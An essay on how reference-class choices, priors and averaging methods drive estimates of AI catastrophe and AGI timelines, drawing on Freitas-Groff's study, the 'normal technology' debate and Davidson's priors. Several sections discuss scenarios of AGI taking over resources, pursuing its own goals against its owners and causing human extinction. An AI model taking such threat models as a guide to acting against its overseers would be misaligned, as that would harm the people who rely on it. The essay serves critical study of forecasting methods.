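# Reference class shopping and forking paths in AI risk estimates

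## Reference classes, flexible analysis and the estimates in question

Published estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe this century range from under one in a million to near certainty. Catastrophe here usually means human extinction or something close to it, such as a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many of the people making these estimates are careful and have read much the same evidence. They also disagree, often by decades, about when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though exact definitions vary.

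Some of the gap reflects different beliefs about the technology, but much of it comes from choices an analyst has to make before producing a number: which past events resemble the arrival of powerful AI, what probability to start from, how to split the question into parts, and how to word it. A fork is a point in an analysis where more than one choice is defensible and the choice can change the result. The forking paths are all the analyses that someone could reasonably have done, and readers usually see only one of them. Reference class shopping means choosing the set of past cases, knowingly or not, because of the answer it gives.

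### The reference class problem

A 22-year-old driver wants to know her chance of having an accident in the coming year. Her insurer can look up how often accidents happen among drivers under 25, women, owners of her model of car, or people who drive home from night shifts. She belongs to all of these classes, and their accident rates differ. Suppose 10% of drivers under 25 have an accident in a given year and 4% of women drivers do. Both figures could be accurate, but she can't tell from the accident records which one to use. The class she chooses is her reference class, and the difficulty of justifying that choice is the reference class problem.

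The insurer can combine the classes into one of women under 25 who drive that car and work night shifts, but each added condition leaves fewer drivers to count. With enough conditions, the class contains only her, with four years of driving and no accidents.

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (first published in 1866). He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten consumptives, and asked what to advise an Englishman with consumption. Hans Reichenbach, the twentieth-century philosopher of science who gave the problem its modern name, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible advice, but it does not always single out one class. There may be good statistics on young drivers and on women drivers but none on young women drivers, and neither class is narrower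 than the other in any useful sense.

In "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem also arises for people who don't define probability as a frequency. Someone who defines it as the share of equally possible cases has to decide how to divide up the cases. Someone who defines it as the tendency of a kind of set-up to produce an outcome has to say which kind, since any actual set-up is of many kinds at once. Subjectivists, who define a probability as a degree of belief, or credence, avoid the problem if they allow any coherent set of credences, but then probability no longer offers guidance about what to believe. If they require credences to fit the record, they have to say which record. Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion. A driver has one chance of an accident given that she is young, and another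 given that she is a woman. This explains how one event can have several probabilities, but the driver still has to decide which of them to act on.

Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar argument against the philosopher Jonathan Fuller, who proposed treating medical probabilities as credences about the individual patient. Devanesan argues that calling a probability a credence does not solve the reference class problem, because the hard part is deciding which objective considerations to base the credence on. The same holds for probabilities of AI catastrophe, which authors commonly present as personal credences.

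Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that purely statistical tools can efficiently minimise the reference class problem across many simultaneous predictions, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. Such tools can help an insurer with a million policies, but not a forecaster of the first AGI, who has only one case.

### The outside view and the evidence for it

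The best-known argument for using reference classes, even though the choice of class is so open, comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they distinguished evidence about the case at hand from evidence about how similar cases turned out, and observed that people rely on evidence about the case at hand even when it is scanty and unreliable. For example, a building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and a planner who thinks through the details of the project tends to miss this. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long such projects usually take. Forecasters now call this the outside view, and reasoning from the details of the case the inside view.

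In Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, the forecaster picks a reference class, finds its average, makes an intuitive estimate of the case, judges how well such intuitions predict outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, and then adjusts the estimate toward the average based on that judgment. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books in its category sell 4,000 on average, and predictability is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. This result depends heavily on the choice of reference class. If the publisher had used the same author's earlier books, and those had sold 10,000 on average, the same procedure would have given 11,200. Kahneman and Tversky recognized this, noting that an expert will usually think of several classes, and that a broad class gives better statistics while a narrow one gives a closer comparison.

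In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman tells the story that made the idea famous. A team in Israel was writing a textbook for a school curriculum, and its members guessed they would need about two more years. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. Kahneman warns against relying on this story, because the accuracy of the forecast was "surely a fluke". He adds that the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer only if the reference class is "properly chosen".

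*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) provides better evidence. The researchers asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their theses. Those who finished before the researchers closed their records had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. In a later experiment, 123 students predicted when they would complete a short computer assignment. Without prompting, their predictions were too optimistic by 1.3 days on average, and recalling past assignments only reduced this to 1.0 days. When students had to work out what their past record implied for this assignment, the bias fell to 0.1 days. But predictions still missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 without the exercise, and the errors now fell in both directions. The outside view therefore nearly eliminated the optimistic bias, which is useful, but left individual forecasts about as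 far off as before.

The largest body of data comes from public works. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that roads cost on average 20.4% more to build than planners had forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and railways 44.7% more. Forecasts had not improved in seventy years. Flyvbjerg's remedy is to forecast from the distribution of outcomes in comparable projects, a method that the British government adopted for large transport schemes in 2004. Bias still seems able to enter through the choice of comparable projects, although Flyvbjerg says the method bypasses human bias by going straight to outcomes. For example, suppose a guided busway, on which buses run along a fixed track, has a budget of 100 million pounds. The method would forecast a cost of about 120 million pounds if the busway were classed as a road and about 145 million if it were classed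 as a railway, so a planner who wants approval has a reason to class it as a road.

The evidence for reference class forecasting may not extend to AI catastrophe, which would be an unprecedented outcome of an unfamiliar technology. Theses, assignments and railways have hundreds of finished precedents whose outcomes the forecaster can check. Kahneman and Tversky put the date of a cure for leukaemia among problems that are "essentially unique", where little or no evidence from similar cases exists, and they described their procedure as a suggestion that no one had yet evaluated systematically. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that precedent may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any on record.

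### How flexible analysis misleads

Psychologists discovered how open choices can affect a result by looking at their own experiments. By convention, a finding in psychology counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, meaning that data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. A researcher who fixes a single test in advance and studies an effect that does not exist will therefore get a false positive about one time in twenty. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) examined how this rate changes when researchers leave some choices open. They called such choices researcher degrees of freedom. They generated 15,000 sets of random data containing no effect, analysed each in several ordinary ways, and counted how often at least one analysis came out significant.

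| Choice left open | False positives |
|---|---|
| Add ten observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Adjust for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop any one, or none | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Each choice does little harm alone, but together they raise the chance of a false positive to roughly 60%, which is about the chance of getting at least one from eighteen independent tests at the 5% level (1 − 0.95<sup>18</sup>).

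To demonstrate the problem, Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment and reported that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger by date of birth, with a p-value of 4%. Their first report was truthful but left out a third group who had heard a different song, a dozen or so other questions, and the fact that the researchers had looked at the results after roughly every ten participants before deciding whether to continue. It also included only the analysis that adjusted for the age of each participant's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 33%.

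Hunting through analyses until one is significant is commonly called p-hacking. Simmons and colleagues thought it usually came from ambiguity combined with the wish for a result, rather than from fraud. In about thirty articles on reaction times, they found researchers discarding responses as "too slow" at cut-offs anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, any of which is easy to defend. They did not think Bayesian statistics would solve the problem, because it adds another choice: the prior, which is the probability the analyst assigns before considering the evidence at hand and then updates.

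Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a researcher can have this problem even after running only one analysis, with no wish to cheat. Write *y* for the data and φ for the choices about exclusions, categories and comparisons. If the researcher fixes φ beforehand, the 5% limit on false positives holds. If different data would have led the researcher to different choices, then φ depends on the data, as φ(*y*), and the limit no longer holds.

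One of their examples is Beall and Tracy's study, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. A pattern in red alone or pink alone would have fit the theory just as well. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. In the same journal in the same year, Durante and colleagues compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Both teams could truthfully say they were following the literature.

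Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to judge researchers who report a p-value on what they would have done with different data, because a p-value is a claim about data they never saw. They have some sympathy for researchers who say only what their data showed, but those researchers must then give up the p-value as evidence. AI risk estimates rarely come with p-values, so they usually have no 5% false positive rate to inflate. But the people making them do choose reference classes and priors with a fair idea of how each choice will affect the result.

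### Shopping, drift and disagreement

Suppose the young driver asks a broker for a quote. If the broker looks up every class she belongs to and picks the lowest figure to win her business, that is deliberate shopping. Flyvbjerg calls it lying when planners do the equivalent and understate costs to get funding.

A different broker has no such aim but expects her to be a safe driver. The table for under-25s gives 10%, which looks high, so the broker wonders whether the class fits. Young men probably account for most of those accidents, so the broker turns to the table for women. That table gives 4%, which looks about right, and the broker stops checking. Every step was reasonable, and the broker would sincerely deny having shopped around, but the choice of class still depended on the expected answer.

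Suppose two actuaries have argued for years over whether age or sex better predicts accidents. Each would keep her reference class whatever figure it gave, so their disagreement is honest, but their estimates still differ by a factor of two and a half.

Reference class shopping, as defined above, describes what both brokers did but not what either actuary did. Readers may not be able to tell them apart, since all four may publish the same two numbers. They differ in whether they would have kept the class if its frequency had come out ten times higher, and a published estimate seldom contains any evidence of that. Preregistration, which means recording the method publicly before anyone can know the result, would provide some evidence. Multiverse analysis, which means running every defensible combination of choices and reporting all the results, shows how much the choice mattered, whatever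 the analyst's motive.

### Two calculations

Many estimates of AI risk combine a prior with a short record, and the usual device is the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about an unknown frequency. One can think of a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior as *a* imaginary events and *b* imaginary non-events added to the real record. After *s* events in *n* trials, the estimated probability of an event in the next trial, known as the posterior mean, is

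(*s* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*).

The driver has had no accidents in four years, so *s* = 0 and *n* = 4. If the insurer starts from the 10% class with a Beta(1, 9) prior, her estimated risk for next year is 1/14, or 7.1%. If she starts from the 4% class with Beta(1, 24), it is 1/29, or 3.4%. An insurer who ignores both classes and treats every frequency as equally likely uses Beta(1, 1) and gets 1/6, or 16.7%.

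More data normally reduces the effect of such differences, but a record without events does so poorly. With 30 accidents in 300 driver-years, changing the prior from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(2, 1) moves the estimate from 10.3% to 10.6%. With no accidents in 300 driver-years, the same change moves it from 0.33% to 0.66%. The estimate doubles because the numerator is just *a* when there are no accidents. No AI catastrophe of the kind in question has happened, so anyone who applies the formula to one faces the same problem.

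The other calculation is averaging. Say one forecaster puts a risk at 10% and another at 1 in 100,000. The arithmetic mean, half the sum, is about 5%. The geometric mean, the square root of the product, is 0.1%, fifty times lower. The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks one of the forecasters has the correct probability and that each is equally likely to be the one who does. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both are off by some multiple and that the truth lies between them on a logarithmic scale. The geometric mean is also much more sensitive to very low estimates. If the second forecaster drops to 1 in 10 million, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean falls to 0.01%.

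## Zach Freitas-Groff's reference classes for AI catastrophe

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected classes of events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might resemble and used their frequencies to set a prior probability that AGI wipes out humanity. The prior for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes one trusts and how one combines them. Freitas-Groff, who calls the exercise rough and warns against treating it as definitive, published the spreadsheet so that readers could try their own weights.

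The table gives the results for the first fifty years of superhuman AGI. A few extreme estimates cause any large gap between the two means in a row.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species | 0 | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction risks | 0 | 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Past inventions | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
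| AI incidents to date | 0 | 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Product defects | 0.000000021% | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |

### New species and known extinction risks

The class with the most weight is the arrival of species with abilities their neighbours lacked, above all humans. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived. Counting genera (groups of closely related species) instead raises the loss to 67%, the highest figure in the table. Other apes are also clever, but as far as Freitas-Groff could tell, they have never caused an extinction. Averaging over all eight great ape species, including humans, lowers the figure from 50% to 6.25% per species, and averaging over all 450 or so primate species lowers it to 0.11%. In another comparison, each new predatory mammal that people bring to an island raises a given bird species' chance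 of dying out by roughly 0.6 percentage points.

The comparison with species already underlies much informal worry about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that ours could come to depend on machines in the same way. Freitas-Groff adds that most arguments for AI risk are about intelligence in general, so they should also apply to intelligent animals, which makes the animal record a fair test of them. But animals drive each other to extinction through disease, predation and over-harvesting, which may bear little resemblance to how an AI would cause extinction. The figures could be too low because an AGI might keep improving itself, or too high because humans get to design it, and Freitas-Groff has no strong view either way.

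Humans took tens of thousands of years to kill off the megafauna, but Freitas-Groff's estimate covers only fifty. An AGI that worked at the pace of a biological species would cause almost no extinctions in that time, while one whose effects grew with the amount of computing it did could cause as many as humans have in their whole history. Freitas-Groff gives weight to both assumptions, but leaves out possibly the closest comparison, the other human species that *Homo sapiens* outlived. Perhaps one in eighteen of those (about 5.6%) died out because of us, though the evidence is thin.

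The class of known threats to humanity has an arithmetic mean more than a thousand times lower. It includes only estimates with some empirical basis, and contains sixteen yearly probabilities for dangers such as large asteroids, supernovae, nuclear war and synthetic biology. The highest is a 1 in 90,000 chance per year that bioterrorism kills all eight billion people. This estimate assumes that the sizes of attacks follow a power law, under which very large attacks are rare but never impossible. Multiplying it by fifty years gives 0.056%, the maximum for the class.

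Freitas-Groff has two reasons for including these threats. Someone who read about AGI and supervolcanoes without knowing what other people thought of either might find the two cases about equally convincing. It is also hard to kill every person, whatever the cause. The main reason against including them is that an AI system with its own goals might pursue survivors, which asteroids don't do. Freitas-Groff therefore expects the figures to be too low for AGI. They could still be too high, since scientists have worked out how an asteroid might end humanity, and the case that AGI could do so is more speculative.

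### Past inventions, AI incidents and product defects

AGI most obviously belongs among inventions. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would cause extinction. None of them did, so the estimate depends entirely on how many there were and on the prior. The study uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, so with no extinctions in *n* threatening inventions, the estimated chance for the next one is

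0.5 / (*n* + 1).

Counting seven inventions gives 0.5/8, or 6.25%, and counting 81 gives 0.5/82, or 0.61%. These are almost exactly the top and bottom of the study's range, though both are based on the same history. The 0.61% comes from counting each threatening invention separately, and the 6.25% from estimating what share of today's emerging technologies people plausibly describe as extinction risks and assuming that the same share of past technologies would have qualified. Grouping the inventions into distinct categories gives 5%.

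The prior matters as well. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives 1/(*n* + 2), which is nearly double.

| | 7 inventions | 81 inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 6.25% | 0.61% |
| Estimate with Beta(1, 1) | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| Rate that would leave a 1% chance of no extinctions | 48% | 5.5% |

An analyst who counts few inventions as threatening and uses the uniform prior gets an estimate eighteen times higher than one who counts many and uses the other prior. The bottom row, calculated with a formula from the study, shows that the record can rule out little. If each of seven inventions had carried a 48% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving them all. Freitas-Groff accepts that the definition of a threatening invention is subjective and treats the estimates as upper bounds, because they ignore everything else we know, including how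 long humans have lasted.

The record of AI accidents is too sparse to support an extrapolation to human extinction. Freitas-Groff took a public database of incidents going back to 1982, fitted statistical distributions to the number of people harmed, and used them to estimate the yearly chance of eight billion deaths. Three definitions of harm and four ways of fitting gave twelve results, nine of which were zero. The other three all used a Pareto distribution, whose long tail allows for events far larger than any seen so far, and ranged from 1 in 43,000 to 1 in 9,600 a year. None of the distributions passed a test of fit. Freitas-Groff considers AI systems a natural reference class for AGI but finds this one uninformative about extinction, and expects its estimates to be too low because future systems will be more powerful.

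Product defects have the opposite problem, with plenty of data but no clear way to apply it. Manufacturers eventually recall 58.5% of American car models for some fault, and 8.2% for a fault that could kill. Drug companies withdraw 1.35% of new drugs over safety. The study puts the chance of dying from a recalled meat product at about 1 in 5 billion. These figures differ by a factor of almost three billion because they use different thresholds for what counts as going wrong. A fault as common in superhuman AI as faulty airbags are in cars might be harmless or might kill everyone, and we can't tell which from car recalls. Recall rates also rise when regulators become stricter, so a high rate may be a sign of caution.

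### Weights, zeros and outcomes

Freitas-Groff starts from equal weights, lowers them for estimates that largely repeat each other, and then adjusts the weights further where intuition is strong enough. Weighting lowers the average of the fifteen product defect estimates from 8.7% to 2.29%. Across classes, new species get the most weight, followed by known extinction risks, and the others get far less. Weighting the five classes equally would lower the overall arithmetic mean from 3.75% to 2.6% and raise the geometric mean from 0.032% to 0.086%. The choice between the means matters much more than the weights do, since Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean is 116 times the geometric mean.

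A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the study replaces any 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value in the set, which statisticians call winsorising. For AI incidents, this turns nine zeros into nine estimates of 1 in 43,000 a year. The zeros stayed in the arithmetic mean, which explains why the main table shows a higher geometric mean than arithmetic mean for that class. That can't happen when both use the same small probabilities. Replacing the zeros in the arithmetic mean too would raise it from 0.072% to 0.159%. The maximum in the same row, 0.104%, is lower than the geometric mean, which is also impossible. It seems to be the ten-year figure copied into the fifty-year table, where the maximum should be about 0.5%.

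The known extinction risks include the collapse of the vacuum of space, a hypothetical change in physics that would destroy everything. The study lists its probability as 10<sup>−660</sup> a year, but the summary table gives the lowest value in the class as 0, so the replacement rule seems to have applied here too. With the original figure and equal weights, the geometric mean of the sixteen risks would be around 10<sup>−48</sup> a year. The study reports about 7 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, which is far more sensible, but the difference of about forty orders of magnitude comes from how the spreadsheet handles one entry that has nothing to do with AI.

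Freitas-Groff also had to define catastrophe, and estimated takeover as well as extinction. Takeover means the share of the resources now available to humans that AGI would control. The priors for it run from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% and 26%. The reference classes include humans, who use about half of the world's land, and governments and companies, which Freitas-Groff treats as superhuman intelligences of a sort because they combine many minds. American government spending equals about 44% of the economy. McKinsey and Goldman Sachs reports on automation, extrapolated fifty years ahead, imply that AI would do more than half of all work. Several inventions have transformed society but none has ended it, so the formula that gives a few per cent for extinction gives up to 17.8% for transformation.

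Takeover in this sense need not be bad, because people might still decide what the AI does with the resources. Extinction leaves out futures in which humans survive but permanently lose control, so Freitas-Groff places existential risk between the two. A writer who wants one number for "AI catastrophe" could use the same document to defend either 4% or 16%. The upper mean of 26% is doubtful. It is a geometric mean for the first fifty years, but the corresponding figures are 0.8% for the first ten years and 3.3% for all time. For these figures to be consistent, AGI would have to take a quarter of the world's resources and then give most of them back. Combining the study's four takeover classes with equal weights gives about 5%.

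### Reference class tennis

Freitas-Groff concludes that risks in the single digits or low double digits fit the historical record, and that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large". The phrase "reference class tennis" comes from a debate that began in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality. A contributor argued that belief in a technological singularity, in which machines smarter than people rapidly remake the world, belongs in the same reference class as all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. There have been many such beliefs, and by the contributor's count none has come true.

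Readers replied that the Industrial Revolution did bring a new world, and so did farming. If the reference class is enormous changes in society instead of prophecies of a new world, the success rate is no longer zero. The economist Robin Hanson objected that religious prophecies come with little or no detailed argument, so their failure is weak evidence of how often detailed arguments fail. He asked for a list of past long-range forecasts about science and technology, with a record of how each turned out. That would have been a better class than either side was using, but someone would have had to compile the list.

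Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expected machines to improve themselves with dramatic results, called the exchange "reference class tennis." He would class self-improving AI with the origin of life and the origin of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look foolish. Hanson classed AI with farming and industry, which had each sped up economic growth, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky pointed out that whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class and not the others.

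Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for cases like a student's homework. Suppose a student planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days before the deadline but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days before it. If the student plans to finish the next one 8 days early, one day early is a much better guess, because the next assignment is similar to the last three. He proposed a test to separate such cases from the rest: if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other, the reasoning is only an analogy, and the experiments that support the outside view don't justify trusting it. The theses and computer assignments in Buehler and colleagues' experiments easily pass this test, but guessing the date of the singularity from the failure of ancient prophecies fails it.

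Some readers thought the rule too strict. Since 1800, people have repeatedly feared that coal, food or oil would run out and growth would stop, and a forecaster who ignored the details and assumed the usual growth of 2 or 3% a year would have done well. Yudkowsky answered that things had happened to turn out as before in these cases, and that the same forecaster would have missed nuclear weapons, powered flight and the moon landing. Others argued that even treating this year's homework like last year's requires judging how similar they are, so homework differs from AI only in degree. They were right, but almost any reasonable measure of similarity gives the same answer for homework.

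For inventions, however, the result depends on which features are compared. Gunpowder, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses have little in common in how they work, who can make them or how they kill. On those features, AGI differs no more from a nuclear weapon than a nuclear weapon does from gunpowder, so it passes the test. But no past invention formed plans and carried them out against its owner's wishes. If the danger of AGI lies in its ability to do that, it fails the test, because all the other members of the class lack that ability.

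New species are a good enough reference class for an AGI with its own goals, since humans and island rats both acted for themselves. But the threatened animals did not design, train or test either species, and people would do all three with AGI. The megafauna figure of 50% also comes from a single species, so there are no differences within the class to compare. Adding the other apes and primates fixes this, but they lack the abilities that made humans dangerous.

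So Yudkowsky's rule does not pick between the two classes. It gives a clear answer when people already agree on which similarities matter, but that is most of what they disagree about with AGI. The rule does show that the 6.69% for new species and the 3.94% for inventions are much less trustworthy than Flyvbjerg's average for railways, though all three are outside views.

### One class, many classes or no outside view

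Yudkowsky himself proposed setting analogies aside and reasoning about causes, though he accepted that this supports only weak and vague predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, thought the vocabulary was part of the problem. In 2021 he listed the things he had heard people call an outside view, including extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class. He argued that the experiments support reference classes, and that the other methods were getting credit for that evidence because they shared the label. He proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they were using.

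Kokotajlo's proposal to replace "outside view" with more specific terms would help readers of Freitas-Groff's study, which uses several of the methods Kokotajlo lists. Car recalls are a reference class in the original sense. But Freitas-Groff extrapolates a trend to estimate the share of the economy that AI will run, and extends a curve far beyond its data to estimate the chance of an AI incident killing eight billion people. The weights come partly from intuition. Yudkowsky doubted that new terms would help much, since people could pick a convenient class and call that "reference class forecasting" instead. But a critic could then at least ask which class they chose and why.

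A different response is to use many reference classes. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), the forecaster David Manheim considered how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un would live. Male life expectancy in North Korea was 68, and Kim's father and grandfather had lived to 70 and 82. But Kim is also the dictator of a small nuclear power who knows what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after Libya gave up its weapons programme, and nobody else is in that class. Manheim argued that a reference class always depends on a model of the world. A demographer and a political scientist will choose different classes, and since nobody can say in advance which is right, a good forecaster consults several.

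Freitas-Groff did this for AGI and gives two reasonable arguments for it. Some classes are more plausible than others, so the spread of their results suggests a sensible range. The exercise also shows which classes someone needs to reach a given answer. For instance, only one comparison in the study, the megafauna that humans wiped out, supports an extinction risk of 50% or more. The second argument is stronger because it holds however a reader weights the classes, while the first assumes that the classes someone happened to think of are a fair sample of those that exist.

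That assumption is hard to defend. One reader of *Multitudinous outside views* noted that a forecast of a share price could take any subset of companies as its class. Twenty companies already give more than a million subsets, and AGI has no fixed list of comparison cases. Manheim, replying to readers, expected forecasters to do best by modelling what drives the outcome and then using past cases to estimate the parts of that model, rather than by relying on weights. That work is mostly done for share prices, since the size of the move traders expect can be estimated from option prices, but there is no agreed model of what would make an AGI dangerous.

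*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) avoids the weighting problem by using each reference class for a different purpose. It compares AI to nuclear technology for irreversible global risks, to the Industrial Revolution for changes to work and productivity, and to the past fifty years of computing for what stays the same. These comparisons are useful for deciding what to worry about, but they do not produce a probability.

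### Normal technology or a new species

The choice between inventions and species became a public dispute in April 2025, when the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay called "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to have large effects, but over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions take a long time to change how they work. They contrast this with utopian and dystopian visions, which they say treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question.

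People had argued before about which reference class to use for AI. *The Technology Bucket Error* (2023) challenged the habit of treating AI as one more technology. A commenter replied that all human decisions rest on past information, which suggests AI will be a useful tool whose progress eventually levels off. But past information also includes the extinction of the mammoths, so someone still has to decide which of it is relevant to AI.

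*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2027), describes its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor as "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, with each version building a better one, until the resulting systems can do things no earlier technology could. On that view, how long factories took to adopt electric motors is irrelevant, but the history of electricity becomes relevant again if self-improvement stalls. The two sides choose different reference classes mainly because they disagree about this mechanism, as Manheim would predict, and more precedents are unlikely to settle that disagreement.

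*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attacks the class more directly. Electricity may well show that general-purpose technologies take time to spread, but that does not show that AI is such a technology, since AI does the thinking itself, whereas earlier ones helped people think. The essay also argues that reasoning from continuity rules out too much. If the failure of past predictions of upheaval counted against every new one, no change could ever exceed those before it, yet some have. This objection works against anyone who treats continuity as certain, but less well against someone who treats upheaval as rare and asks for strong evidence of it.

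After rejecting the comparison to electricity, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* offers chess as a precedent. Chess experts insisted for years that computers could not beat the best players, and after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov maintained that a person and a computer together would beat any computer alone. According to the essay, the person no longer added anything by about 2013. It predicts that similar claims about people working alongside AI will fail too. Chess is a fair comparison for a narrow skill with fixed rules, but it is another disputable reference class, and whether running a hospital is like chess is as open a question as whether AI is like electricity.

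Sceptics have a corresponding complaint about the claim that "AI is different". Whatever precedent they raise, someone can imagine a system intelligent enough to be an exception, and since that system does not exist yet, no observation of current AI counts against the claim. A believer can answer this by saying in advance what would make the precedents apply again, such as AI systems doing most AI research without progress speeding up.

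Accepting that AI is a normal technology doesn't settle how worried to be, either. In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026), Manheim argues that the largest technological revolutions harmed most of the people who lived through them, though their descendants gained. Farming brought some ten thousand years of worse health, and industrialization brought roughly a century of dangerous factories, pollution and disease. If each harmful period is a hundred times shorter than the last, AI's would last a year, which Manheim suggests could be terrible. He acknowledges that two data points are a weak basis for a trend.

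To find further examples, Manheim asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations and then for their near-term impact, and it listed only benefits. He then asked whether there was "a plausible case" that each had been net negative for most people affected at first, and it listed harms. He admits that the question was leading and that he had reached his conclusion before looking for evidence. Few people disclose this much about a search for precedents, and a reader who saw only the second list would not know that the first existed. He also names exceptions, such as vaccines and modern sanitation, which were beneficial from the start, so whether to expect early harm from AI depends on whether it is more like factories or modern sanitation.

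For extinction, the choice between technology and species as the reference class matters less than the dispute over it suggests. In Freitas-Groff's table, new species look more dangerous than past inventions by the arithmetic mean (6.69% against 3.94%), but less dangerous by the geometric mean (0.524% against 2.78%). Narayanan and Kapoor would accept none of these numbers, because they object to putting probabilities on AI catastrophe at all. For anyone who does use them, the choices within each class matter more. Counting all primates instead of humans alone divides the megafauna figure by 450, and counting 81 threatening inventions instead of seven divides the estimate for inventions by ten.

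## Tom Davidson's and Ajeya Cotra's models of when AGI arrives

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on the same kinds of choices as forecasts of the harm it might do. Two of the most detailed came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the blogger Scott Alexander said probably held most of the money in the field (*Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten, 2022). In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, circulated a draft that gave roughly even odds that transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive by 2050. In March 2021 her colleague Tom Davidson published a report that gave AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2100.

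Davidson and Cotra have slightly different targets, since Davidson's AGI has to do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as any person. But their forecasts differ mostly because they used different methods. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when someone could afford it. Davidson deliberately ignored how AI works and asked how long ambitious research usually takes.

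### A run of failed trials

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. Once a year, this person hears how much effort has gone into AI research and that AGI does not exist yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should assign in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. In the simplest version, each year is a trial that might have produced AGI, and 64 trials have failed.

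The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on the similar problem of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, uses the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). Applied to AGI, it gives a 1/66 chance of arrival in the year after 64 failures.

Davidson's model keeps the one imaginary success but lets the number of imaginary failures, *b*, vary. The chance of success on the first trial is then 1/(*b* + 1). After 64 failures, the chance of failing again next year is (*b* + 64)/(*b* + 65), the year after that (*b* + 65)/(*b* + 66), and so on. When we multiply sixteen of these fractions together, nearly everything cancels and leaves (*b* + 64)/(*b* + 80), so the chance of AGI within sixteen years is

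16 / (*b* + 80).

| *b* | Chance on the first trial | AGI within 16 years, after 64 failures | AGI within 16 years, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 19.8% | 94% |
| 99 | 1/100 | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| 299 | 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| 999 | 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

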